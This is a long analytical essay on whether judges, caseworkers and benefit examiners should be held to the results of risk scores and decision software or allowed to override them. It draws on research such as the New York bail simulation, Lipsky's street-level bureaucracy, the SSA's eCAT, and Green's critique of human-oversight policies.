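Someone who wants to hold staff to the tool's result can accept all this and still prefer to adjust the tool to account for the harm that errors cause. A hospital worried about missed cases can lower the score at which nurses must call a doctor. The lower threshold applies to every patient, including those whose nurse has noticed nothing wrong.

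### The New York bail simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what a court system might gain if an algorithm made its bail decisions. They used records of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and trained a machine learning model on defendants whom judges had released.

The researchers' main difficulty was the selective labels problem, which arises when outcomes are known for only some people. Here they were known only for defendants whom judges released, so nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. It is risky to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the record omits.

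Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, explain how the study dealt with this. The courts in effect assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges released many defendants similar to those strict judges detained, so the researchers could see what the released defendants did. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried several assumptions about hidden reasons. They also chose bail because the law limited judges to a narrow question about risk. A sentencing judge may also want to punish or deter, so a judge who disagrees with a risk score at sentencing has not necessarily made a bad prediction.

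In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date. According to a US Bureau of Justice Assistance digest based on the 2017 working paper, missed court dates would fall by 24.7% and other types of crime by 11.1%.

The judges' errors were consistent with Meehl's diagnosis. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from across the range of predicted risk instead of simply detaining the next riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and detaining low-risk people accused of serious ones. A second model, trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of defendants' behavior, would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions. It followed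 their general approach, including its faults, but applied it consistently.

These are estimates for a policy that no court followed, and the researchers built their model for the study. The estimates do not show that a simpler tool such as the PSA would produce similar gains.

The judges might also have had better reasons than the data revealed. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for this, and *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes how it works on the same New York records. The test checks whether any combination of priorities and private information could justify a judge's decisions if the judge predicted risk accurately. If none could, the judge is making systematic mistakes.

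Among the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 20% failed the test because they did not distinguish enough between defendants at low and high risk of missing court. This result depends on the assumption that the judges' priorities varied only with a few recorded facts, such as the defendant's age or whether the charge was a felony. If judges were reluctant to detain parents of young children, and those parents missed more hearings, the judges' leniency could show up in the test as bad prediction.

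Rambachan and Ludwig found that a statistical rule would do at least as well as the judges who failed the test, under a range of assumptions about how to weigh detention against missed hearings. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the result was less clear when the rule replaced every judge, because it then depended on that weighting. The reanalysis therefore supports holding some judges to a tool more strongly than holding all judges to one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that in one city 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better, so the distinction matters there too. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so even the finding about judges who failed the test may not describe its courts today.

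### Equal treatment, predictability and cost

In the New York courts, similar people went home or to jail depending on which judge was sitting. That difference made the research possible, but it is hard to defend to a defendant. A binding tool would remove it even if the tool were no more accurate than the average judge, and supporters can reasonably regard this as a gain in itself. The Australian government also appealed to consistency when it defended its aged care tool.

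Fixed results also help people plan and complain. A Universal Credit claimant who knows the regulations can work out next month's award, and an adviser can show where a calculation departs from the rules. It is much harder to predict what an unknown caseworker will find persuasive, or to prove that the caseworker was more generous to someone else. Discretion may also favour people who are articulate or have a lawyer.

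Formulas can also save money. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas are not always cheaper. Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality test, a job that took most clinicians, at $30 an hour, 10 to 40 minutes.

Reviewing the tool's output also takes staff time. If staff spend 10 minutes on each of the 1,000 cases in the first override example, they work about 167 hours to get five more cases right, or about 33 hours per additional correct case. An agency might help more people by spending that time on its backlog.

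### Wrong targets and shared mistakes

Accuracy is a reason to follow a tool only if the tool predicts something relevant to the decision. Designers often use rearrest as a proxy for crime, but many crimes are never reported, and the number recorded depends partly on how many police officers an area has. A judge who discounts a rearrest score for someone from a heavily policed area may be right about the danger and still have the decision counted in the data as a bad override. The formula for net gain cannot account for this because it uses the recorded outcome as the right answer.

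Supporters can reply that a bad target is a reason to choose a better one, and that judges who rely on their own impressions may also be aiming at the wrong thing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because that outcome depends less on policing. The New York gains also covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and came with a smaller share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. This is a good answer for bail, where the legal question is about risk.

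Meehl's evidence has little bearing on benefits systems like Universal Credit. Universal Credit makes no forecast, so nobody can compare its awards with a later event to see whether the software or a caseworker was right. When two paydays wiped out an award, the dispute was over what the rule should be. The case for binding staff to such a system has to rest on equal treatment, predictability and cost.

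Consistency also spreads mistakes. Suppose that one of a city's 50 judges wrongly believes that people who have recently moved house will not come back to court. About 2% of recent movers will appear before that judge. If the designers of a binding tool make the same mistake, it affects all recent movers. Defenders of such tools usually reply that a shared mistake is easier to find and needs correcting only once, whereas nobody can correct 50 judges by changing a setting. HMRC's experience partly supports them. When it discovered that its travel search covered five years instead of one, it had only one setting to correct, but it had already sent out thousands of letters.

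Somebody also has to discover the mistake. Grove and Meehl suggest having a clerk or trainee tally a formula's hits and misses, which is cheap and works well when every outcome eventually becomes known. In bail cases, however, the court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues could estimate this because other judges had released similar defendants. If every judge had to follow a tool that wrongly recommended detaining people who had recently moved, no recent movers would go free before trial, and the court would never see them come back for their hearings.

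## The case for letting staff depart from the tool

If judges could depart from such a tool, they would release some recent movers before trial, and the court would learn whether those people came back. Overrides can therefore reveal a tool's mistakes as well as correct them. But most defenders of discretion start by arguing that courts and public agencies ask staff to do things that nobody can fully specify in advance, in written rules or software.

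### Rules written for typical cases

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, asked why junior officials keep so much discretion when their managers repeatedly try to reduce it. He thought that adding rules could give officials more choice. Most American welfare departments had encyclopedic regulations that changed constantly, and rules could be "so voluminous and contradictory" that staff could only apply them selectively. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they had to choose whom to arrest.

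Software can apply thousands of rules without missing any, but it doesn't help when the rules conflict. If one rule requires an agency to pay claims quickly and another requires it to check every claim, somebody has to decide which matters more before a programmer can write the code.

Lipsky also doubted that better-drafted rules would remove the need for judgement. Some situations, such as a fight that a police officer has to break up, are too complicated to set out beforehand. Other work depends on noticing something about a particular person, as when a teacher sees what one child might be able to do. The public wants agencies to be impartial but also to show compassion in special circumstances, and Lipsky observed that reformers go back and forth between these aims. For example, some health planners were giving ambulance dispatchers a script, while others were replacing untrained hospital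 admission clerks with health professionals who could be more sensitive to patients' problems.

He added that discretion gives workers self-respect and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them. These effects may explain why discretion survives, but they are a weak reason to keep it, since a client can feel well treated and still get the wrong decision.

Lipsky thought some public jobs, such as handling gun permit applications, needed little discretion. In *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Busch (2019) found that Norwegian judges and tax caseworkers considered discretion necessary when information was uncertain, the decision was severe or the law was complex. Busch recommended fully automated systems for services to which people are simply entitled. A supporter of discretion can therefore also support using software to calculate an ordinary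 Universal Credit payment.

### Conflicting duties at the front desk

*When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) gives a moral account of this work. Zacka, a political theorist, spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an agency in the northeastern United States that helped poor people apply for food stamps, housing and heating assistance. He had to treat clients fairly, respond to their needs, show them respect and deal with them efficiently, and often could not do all four at once.

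On Zacka's first morning, the agency had just stopped seeing people without appointments because it was so busy with heating claims. When a man with two screaming children heard this, he shouted at Zacka. Zacka thought about dropping everything to help him, but that would have been unfair to people who had stayed calm. He also felt an urge to put the man in his place. He said he was just doing his job and moved on. That afternoon, a case manager whose client had not turned up told Zacka to send her anyone he thought needed to be seen, which meant he had more power than he had told himself that morning.

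A booking system could have followed a consistent rule and given that free appointment to whoever arrived first or to the person with the highest need score. But its designer would have had to decide in advance, for every client, how to weigh fairness to those waiting against one family's urgent need. Zacka thinks public policy depends on frontline staff who can make such compromises as cases arise.

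Zacka also thinks the job makes officials worse at it. A review of his book on an LSE blog describes the three ways he says they go wrong. Indifferent officials hide behind supposedly inflexible procedures. Caregivers devote themselves to a few clients and neglect others with equal claims. Enforcers concentrate on catching people who do not deserve help, and become insensitive to those who do. In his dissertation, Zacka blames the pressures of everyday work and does not expect personal virtue to be enough to resist them. This weakens the case for simply giving staff the right to override a tool, because an exhausted official who used to hide behind a procedure can just as easily hide behind a score.

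### Reconsidering a rule before applying it

In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) apply Lipsky's ideas to software that makes decisions about people. They argue that the biggest difference between officials and algorithms is when they can learn from an unfamiliar case.

An official who meets an unusual case can recognise it as unusual, ask what the rule is for, and change her view of where the line should fall before she decides. A machine learning classifier applies a line already set from past examples. Its designers may retrain it if someone complains, but by then it has decided that case and perhaps many others like it, and some systems are never corrected.

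Their clearest example comes from Facebook, which banned nudity and in 2008 faced protests from mothers whose breastfeeding photographs it had acted against. The company changed its policy to allow such pictures. Its moderation team then met cases that the new policy did not settle, such as photographs in which the baby was not actually feeding, or in which an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The team had to discuss what the exception was meant to protect, and what would follow from each answer, before deciding which photographs to allow.

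Facebook later used algorithms to detect nudity. Such an algorithm compares each of these unusual photographs with patterns from its training and may remove it. The process has no step for considering why the policy allows breastfeeding pictures. A moderator can consider that if the person who posted the photograph appeals, but only after it has been removed.

Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that a system designed to send doubtful cases to staff will not always flag the ones that need a person, because a classifier can be very confident about a case unlike any it has seen. They also doubt that more training data would solve the problem. The way people talked about gender had changed since YouTube's software learned its patterns, and the software stopped adverts on some videos with "transgender" in the title, apparently treating a discussion of gender as sexual content. It restored the adverts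 when the creators removed the word. Some combinations of circumstances are also so rare that a dataset a hundred times larger might contain only one more example.

The Facebook example offers only limited support for frontline discretion. It compares software with a team that had time to debate and was setting a rule for everyone's photographs. This is a good argument for having people who can revise a rule quickly, but it does not establish that each moderator, with a queue of pictures to clear, should depart from the rule when she thinks best.

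The argument also depends on the technology. Alkhatib and Bernstein assumed that algorithms need feedback or more training before they can change what they have learned, and said the situation might improve if this stopped being true. A current language model can take in a policy, its purpose and an unusual case, and write out reasons for an exception before answering. Those reasons may be bad, and researchers would have to test them against the reasons officials give. But many tools in hospitals and courts are still fixed points tables. Neither the PSA nor NEWS2 includes a step for reconsidering what a point is for.

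### Three separate reasons for discretion

Defenders of discretion often combine three reasons that need different kinds of support.

One reason to let staff depart from the tool is that they may have information it lacks. A caseworker may know, for example, that a record belongs to someone else. Researchers can test whether such departures improve accuracy by comparing good overrides with bad ones. Field studies have found that some caseworkers caught wrong scores. If the same fact is repeatedly missing, the agency can add a field for it.

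Adding fields to a tool does not help when its score leaves out an aim, such as mercy, need or proportion. Two arrestees might both score 5 for risk of missing court, but one faces a minor charge and is the only person looking after a small child. A judge could agree that both are equally likely to miss a hearing and still release only her, because detention would do much more harm in her case. A field for childcare might raise her score, since parents without help can find it harder to get to court.

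Saxena and colleagues note a similar problem across public services, where agencies define outcomes such as need poorly and inconsistently. They also report concerns that child welfare tools focus on reducing risk and do little to improve children's lives. A caseworker who accepts slightly more risk so that a child can stay at a good school may be pursuing an aim the tool wasn't designed to serve.

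A judge who predicts badly can easily abuse this reason by describing every failure as mercy. Rambachan and Ludwig's test for systematic mistakes can identify some of these judges. A judge's reasons are also more credible if she wrote them down before anyone knew the outcome.

The remaining reason comes from administrative law. When Parliament gives an authority discretion, English law forbids the authority from applying a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion. In 1919, in *Rex v Port of London Authority Ex parte Kynoch Ltd*, Lord Justice Bankes distinguished an authority that has a policy but still hears applicants from one that refuses to hear a whole class of application, whoever makes it.

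The leading case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board could make grants towards firms' equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders at around £20 each. Lord Reid repeated Bankes's warning that anyone with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears to an application". However, the Lords allowed the Board to have a firm policy as long as it was willing to listen to arguments for an exception, and the company did not get its grant.

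The same principle applies in Hong Kong. *Fetter of discretion*, CLIC's guide for the public, explains that courts can quash a decision that relies rigidly on a blanket policy, because such a policy fixes the outcome whatever the facts of the case. The same objection seems to apply to an authority that has legal discretion but always adopts a tool's result. This is an inference, because these cases were about policies that people wrote and applied themselves.

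The rule also offers limited support for staff discretion. It applies only where the law gives the authority a choice, so it does not help a Universal Credit claimant whose award follows from a formula in the regulations. It requires the authority to listen to requests for exceptions but does not require frontline staff to hear them, so an agency could hold those staff to the tool's result and have a specialist team consider the requests.

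### What staff say they do

These arguments assume that staff who are free to depart from a tool's output will think about it. For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed 13 people who worked in children's services at four sites in the United Kingdom and the United States, for about an hour each. Their tools, three in all, flagged risks to children, gave a risk score or summarised a family's history. Snow asked them how they used the tool and what they would do in three invented cases.

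Nine of the 13 people described combining the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five described ignoring it, and one seemed to defer to it, with two people fitting two descriptions. One of the nine said a high score made her look again at a case she had planned to close, though it might not change her mind. Others used the tool to decide which children to discuss first.

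People who ignored a tool often misunderstood it. Some thought the AI tools could not use qualitative information, when they drew on case notes. But one practitioner had a good reason for her distrust. She had visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. She felt that nobody acted on her complaints about out-of-date data. A colleague with the same tool had joined a pilot to improve the data. Because the data lagged, she used the flags to choose which children to discuss, then gave partner organisations two weeks to collect current information about them.

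Combining a tool with judgement did not make that judgement reliable. In one invented case, a boy had a low risk score but often missed school. Snow told the practitioners that their office had closed an almost identical case the previous week, and that the child turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said they would now treat the boy more cautiously. Snow interpreted this as a vivid memory distorting their judgement, though she acknowledges that the earlier case might also have given them a rational reason to trust the score less. She found some form of bias in seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own views.

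The interviews are better evidence of how staff think about these tools than of how often they defer to them. Five of the 13 interviewees were not yet using the tool and described what they expected to do. The tools' designers had arranged the interviews. At least one office had told staff not to rely on the score alone, so an interviewee who did so would have had a reason not to mention it. People may also defer without noticing. The one practitioner whom Snow counted as deferring first said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. Later in the interview, when asked to imagine a child with five flags whom she had met and was not worried about, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow thinks this may have been ordinary caution about a child's safety.

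Staff may also value discretion for reasons unrelated to how well they use it. In Busch's survey of 125 Norwegian officials, professional identity best explained how important they thought discretion was, followed by the complexity of their decisions. Snow found no evidence that combining a tool with judgement produces better results for families than following the tool or ignoring it. That evidence can only come from studies that compare decisions with outcomes.

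### Prejudice, favour and inconsistency

Officials have long abused their discretion. Alkhatib and Bernstein recall official insurance guidelines that treated racially integrated neighbourhoods as less safe than white ones, and a corrupt Boston police force that took payments to treat organised crime leniently. Lipsky describes prison guards who reported inmates for "silent insolence", which could be just a dirty look. He accepts that officials under pressure may resort to favouritism and stereotypes.

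Supporters of discretion often answer that staff should record their reasons. A guard who has to write down what an inmate did may find little to report. Written reasons also help an appeal court, as their absence in C.W.'s case showed. They would also let an agency separate overrides based on a fact the tool lacked, whose accuracy the agency can check, from those based on need or mercy.

But a supervisor who reads the recorded reasons can miss unfairness that starts before anyone makes a decision. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite research that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have equally good grounds for one, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women ask. If an official approves three quarters of the requests from each group, 45 men and 30 women get an exception. The supervisor will find good reasons in the files and the same approval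 rate for both groups. To find the gap, the agency would have to examine the cases of people who never asked.

Supervision is also limited because, as Lipsky points out, managers want results, while frontline staff also need to get through their work quickly and safely. In Boston, for example, judges could send defendants to programmes such as counselling or job training instead of punishing them. They sent more people than the programmes could take, sometimes ignoring the eligibility rules. The programmes spared judges an unpleasant choice between prison and release without penalty, and their administrators found it hard to refuse because they depended on judges for referrals. Such leniency can look like compassion even when it mainly makes the judge's work easier.

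Supporters of discretion want some inconsistency, because people with the same score may need different treatment. An agency can find out how much of the inconsistency comes from staff rather than applicants by giving identical files to several officials who cannot consult each other. If their decisions differ widely, the applicants' circumstances cannot be the cause. The agency could repeat the exercise after it starts requiring written reasons or closer supervision, to see whether either makes decisions more consistent. It should also count good overrides, because the extra work may discourage staff from making them.

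Professional standards are the hardest of these safeguards to assess. Snow wants agencies to keep paying for training that reduces bias, but in her small sample, years of experience had no apparent connection with how people used the tool. The older research on clinicians and formulas also found that experience made little difference. However, that research measured forecasts, and training may do more to help a judge weigh the harm of detention or a caseworker recognise need. To test this, researchers would first have to agree on which decisions were good, and people with different views on mercy will not all agree.

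## The case for controlling the system instead of relying on a human reviewer

Training, written reasons and closer supervision are meant to improve the reviewer's decisions. Some critics think these measures come too late, because by the time a case arrives, somebody has already chosen what the tool predicts, which facts it uses, what staff see on the screen and how many minutes they get for each file. A nurse or caseworker can sometimes correct a single case, but she can't change those choices. These critics would therefore put most of the controls on the choices, starting with whether to use a tool at all.

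### From officials to programmers

In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that discretion was passing from junior officials to the designers of their software. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) restates the argument and adds newer Dutch cases.

Dutch officials who handled benefits and permits once decided each case themselves. They usually knew the applicant, had few detailed rules to follow and faced little outside scrutiny. At first, they used computers only to type up their decisions. Later, they entered forms into a system and checked its output, so their remaining discretion lay mainly in how they read and entered the facts. In what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the ordinary cases and staff handle those it rejects. The software's developers make many of the choices officials used to make.

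Programmers have to make choices because a statute is rarely precise enough to run as code. Suppose a law pays a benefit to a parent who "lives with" a child. An official can ask a separated couple how they divide the week and interpret the law for that one family. A programmer has to pick a test for every separated couple who applies, such as a shared registered address or at least four nights a week, and decide what happens when the address is missing.

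Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that earlier officials gave female students smaller grants on the assumption that women could sew their own clothes. They think automation has made large agencies faster and in many ways fairer, but they also found design choices that were hard to trace or undo. In 2014, computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions. They also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. In both systems, the rules had built up in old software for so long that even IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the process.

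Mistakes could also spread to other agencies, which used the income figure from a tax assessment to work out means-tested benefits. When staff withdrew a decision that the software had stored as a code, they sometimes could not delete it and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. A reviewer could therefore catch an error and still fail to stop it from reaching the next agency.

This account covers large agencies that process taxes, benefits and fines. Zouridis and colleagues make no claims about the police, social work, schools or courts, although they see some of the same trends there. Their account therefore fits Universal Credit much better than a bail hearing. Some discretion survives even in the agencies it covers. Zouridis and colleagues cite research on inspectors who found ways to protect their freedom of judgement, and a Dutch study which concluded that software had concealed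 frontline discretion without moving it elsewhere. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, find support in the literature both for the view that software restricts discretion and for the view that it assists discretion, depending on the task.

Ministers and senior managers also keep formal control over the programmers. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed changes, which managers approved or rejected. But managers who cannot read the code may know little more about a change than the developers tell them.

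### How eCAT shapes a disability decision

A system's design can influence reasoning even when a person makes every decision. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Examiners, mostly in state offices, consider up to five questions in order: whether the claimant is doing substantial paid work, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches a condition on the agency's list of disabling conditions, whether the claimant can still do a previous job, and whether the claimant can do any other job. They answer these questions in a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT).

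An examiner's answers determine which screens come next. If the examiner enters that a claimant is working, the program shows questions about the work; otherwise it follows another path (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool*, 2011). The program then produces a standard document explaining the decision. If the claimant appeals, this document is part of the record that administrative law judges and eventually federal courts see.

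Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that software such as eCAT can make policy without anyone announcing it. Talbert points out that examiners must use eCAT for initial decisions, and that it controls the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see. If the law permits a line of reasoning but the screens make it hard to reach, that reasoning won't appear in the explanation of the decision. A court then cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to consider it.

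His main example concerns the last of the five questions. Examiners answer it with a set of tables and one separate rule, numbered 204.00, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) published in 1979 to make decisions more consistent, according to its *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024). Some entries in the tables "direct" a decision. If the claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity fit the entry, the examiner doesn't have to consider separately whether suitable jobs exist. Talbert reports that the SSA reconfigured eCAT, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could not mistakenly use Rule 204.00 to direct a decision.

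The agency's instructions make the example less troubling. The Social Security Administration's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) tells staff that Rule 204.00 "never directs a determination", because it involves limitations other than physical strength. Examiners may use the rule only as a framework, so they may still have to consider whether there are enough jobs the person could do. A worked example in the agency's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2016) ends in a refusal for someone who becomes anxious in crowds and cannot work with the public, but can work with colleagues.

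The block now matches a published instruction. It prevents a shortcut but still allows either outcome. Examiners can also write some of their reasoning in their own words. An archived Social Security Administration message directs them to a text box in eCAT for explaining whether a claimant's skills would transfer to another job.

Talbert considers another of his examples stronger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk tool could make about people in detention. He cites a study estimating that this halved the number of releases. An officer could presumably still have released someone, but only by departing from the tool's recommendation, which could no longer be release.

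Talbert would require agencies to disclose the main features of such designs and to consider consulting the public before making changes that substantially alter the available reasoning or the results. These requirements would apply only to mandatory systems that affect interests such as benefits or liberty and shape the record that courts review. Agencies could still make minor changes, such as moving a button, without consulting the public.

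Inspectors who visited eCAT offices found that the screens did not always determine how examiners decided claims. One state agency had four offices, and only one had received training from the eCAT team. In the others, most examiners decided the claim first and filled in the screens afterwards, and their explanations sometimes left out reasons. This is a problem for a court, which would read what looked like a step-by-step analysis without knowing that the examiner had written it to fit a decision already made.

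*The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) sampled 500 claims that examiners had decided without needing a medical consultant's signature. Examiners allowed 39.1% of the 366 claims they processed with the tool (eCAT) and 50.0% of the 134 they processed without it. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 21 percentage points, and claims were not assigned to the tool at random. The inspectors did not check whether the decisions were right, so the gap could reflect more wrongful refusals with eCAT or fewer wrongful awards. They found 11 instances in which an examiner working without eCAT had not addressed a relevant policy issue, and none among the claims processed with it.

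The inspectors also surveyed administrative law judges and attorneys who decide appeals. Of the 52 who replied, 36 found the new explanations sufficient. One complained that a "cookie-cutter approach" made quick answers too easy, while another said that the document brought out weaknesses in the analysis. Their answers don't settle Talbert's concern, because it is easier for a judge to criticise the reasoning in a document than to notice an option the examiner never saw.

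### Green's objection to human oversight

Many governments try to control decision software by requiring a person to take part in the decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, official guides and documents about American risk tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised staff discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that none of these approaches was likely to provide the protection it promised.

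Agencies can easily avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions. In most high-stakes uses a person already makes the final decision, and where nobody does, the agency can appoint someone to approve the results. Twelve of the policies also let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but the request has to come from someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know that the right exists.

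Policies that rely on discretion assume that staff will override the tool at the right times. Green cites experiments in which people discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice. In a study of London police, officers overseeing a facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Policymakers usually call a review "meaningful" if staff can disagree with the tool, understand how it works and consider all other relevant factors. Green found no policy with a standard for deciding whether a review qualifies. He also found little evidence that these conditions help. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model works can make them worse at noticing its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Risk scores can also lead people to give risk more weight than other aims,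 often without realising it.

Like Bainbridge, Green thinks it is unreasonable to ask people to catch the mistakes of a system that outperforms them. But many of the experiments he cites used volunteers, who had no ongoing responsibility for a case and usually lacked the private information a caseworker gets from meeting a family. These experiments suggest that people misjudge predictions when they have the same facts as the tool, but they are weaker evidence that staff cannot notice a fact the tool lacks.

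Green worries that a promise of human review can make a poor tool seem safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest, when sentencing. It required a list of warnings to accompany the score and held that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, so it must be good enough to justify the change. Using the score to tip close cases, as a defender of the court might propose, would require evidence that it improves decisions in those cases. The judge's freedom to ignore the score does not provide that evidence.

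Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that the human review is not genuine. Green responds that if a tool needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive when the tool makes the same mistake repeatedly, but less so for unusual cases, because even a good tool will be used in some cases involving facts that its designers had good reason to leave out.

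### Approval before use

Green would make agencies justify a high-stakes tool before they use it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report explaining why the tool is appropriate. It must rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the tool is, and Green would put police facial recognition in that category. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether rigorous tests show that the tool is accurate, fair and open to inspection. These last two considerations give the following starting points:

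| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is not trustworthy | Mainly or only people decide, with the tool involved only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| Tool is trustworthy | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the tool involved only where research shows a benefit |

If staff will use the tool to make decisions, the agency also has to test the two together, because even an accurate tool can lead staff to worse decisions. Green suggests testing with volunteers first, then with practitioners, and continuing to monitor overrides for patterns such as racial differences once the tool is in use.

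In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on the proposed use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

Under Green's default, people make most high-stakes decisions alone until evidence supports the tool, so the tool must meet a burden of proof that existing practice does not. If the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues is even roughly right about New York, judges working alone were detaining many people unnecessarily, and a long approval process would have prolonged this. An agency could partly address this problem by testing the tool against its current decisions and publishing the error rates of both.

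### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

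Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but he puts more of the responsibility on the companies and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

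One eCAT user told inspectors that only human error, not the software, caused incorrect decisions. But users had also asked for an alert when one part of a claim recorded a person as working and another part recorded the same person as not working. Designers can prevent this examiner error by adding such an alert.

### Objections to predicting at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, questions the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals when agencies or companies base decisions about those people on the predictions. The paper examines eight prominent uses and argues that they all share the same problems, which redesign would not easily remove.

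Some of these problems concern the prediction. The tool may predict a recorded outcome, such as rearrest, that differs from the one that matters, such as crime. The people in the training data may also differ from those the tool later assesses. Many events in a person's life are hard for anyone to forecast.

Even a good prediction leaves other problems. A high risk of missing court does not show that a person should be detained, because he might attend if someone sent a reminder or paid the bus fare. The forecast is also hard to contest, since a detained person cannot prove that he would have returned to court. Wang and colleagues would require developers to justify using predictions this way, instead of leaving critics to show that it does harm.

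A reviewer who corrects individual scores cannot solve these problems, but judges face several of them too. Where the law requires a judge to assess the risk that someone will miss court, removing the tool leaves the judge to make the prediction, perhaps less accurately. The argument for removing it is stronger where an agency could avoid ranking people altogether, for example by sending every defendant a reminder. The argument does not apply to Universal Credit, which makes no prediction.

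### What advance control can miss

Tests before approval are likely to miss rare exceptions. Suppose one kind of exception occurs once in every 1,000 cases. A trial of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing none. The agency would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and somebody would then have to recognise it. If the tool then handles 100,000 cases a year, about 100 of them will involve that exception.

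An agency may also run a different system from the one it tested. HMRC's full travel-data exercise differed from its pilot in its staff, the timing of its tax check and the number of years it searched. A committee that approved the project based on the pilot would have approved a different process from the one used on claimants. This supports stronger control over later changes, but nobody would have submitted the longer search period for approval, because it was an accident.

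Reviewers do catch some errors. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. He also thinks better procedures might help, such as asking staff for a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice, or requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. He doubts these would solve the whole problem. But an agency already using a tool has to keep deciding cases, and it may be able to improve review modestly before it can get a better tool.

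Public approval has its own weaknesses. Green calls robust public participation an open challenge, and a council may approve a bad tool because it saves money or because the people it harms have few votes. Control over design also has to include how many cases a reviewer gets, what she can see and whether she can change the result. Somebody sets these conditions in advance, and a council that examines only the tool's accuracy would miss them.

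### Four disputed questions of fact

Some of the disagreement about who should decide concerns values, such as how much unequal treatment to accept for the sake of mercy. Much of the rest depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

People disagree about whether overrides correct more decisions than they spoil. There is a stronger case for holding staff to the tool's result if their overrides regularly make decisions worse, and for leaving them discretion if the overrides mostly correct mistakes. The answer may also depend on workload, training and the information on the screen, in which case an agency could improve overrides by changing those parts of the system.

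It also matters what happens when nobody can override the tool, including whether staff change the inputs instead. The experience of agencies that have removed the power to override is more direct evidence of this than forecasts are. These agencies include the ones that run Australia's aged care assessments and its job-seeker payment system.

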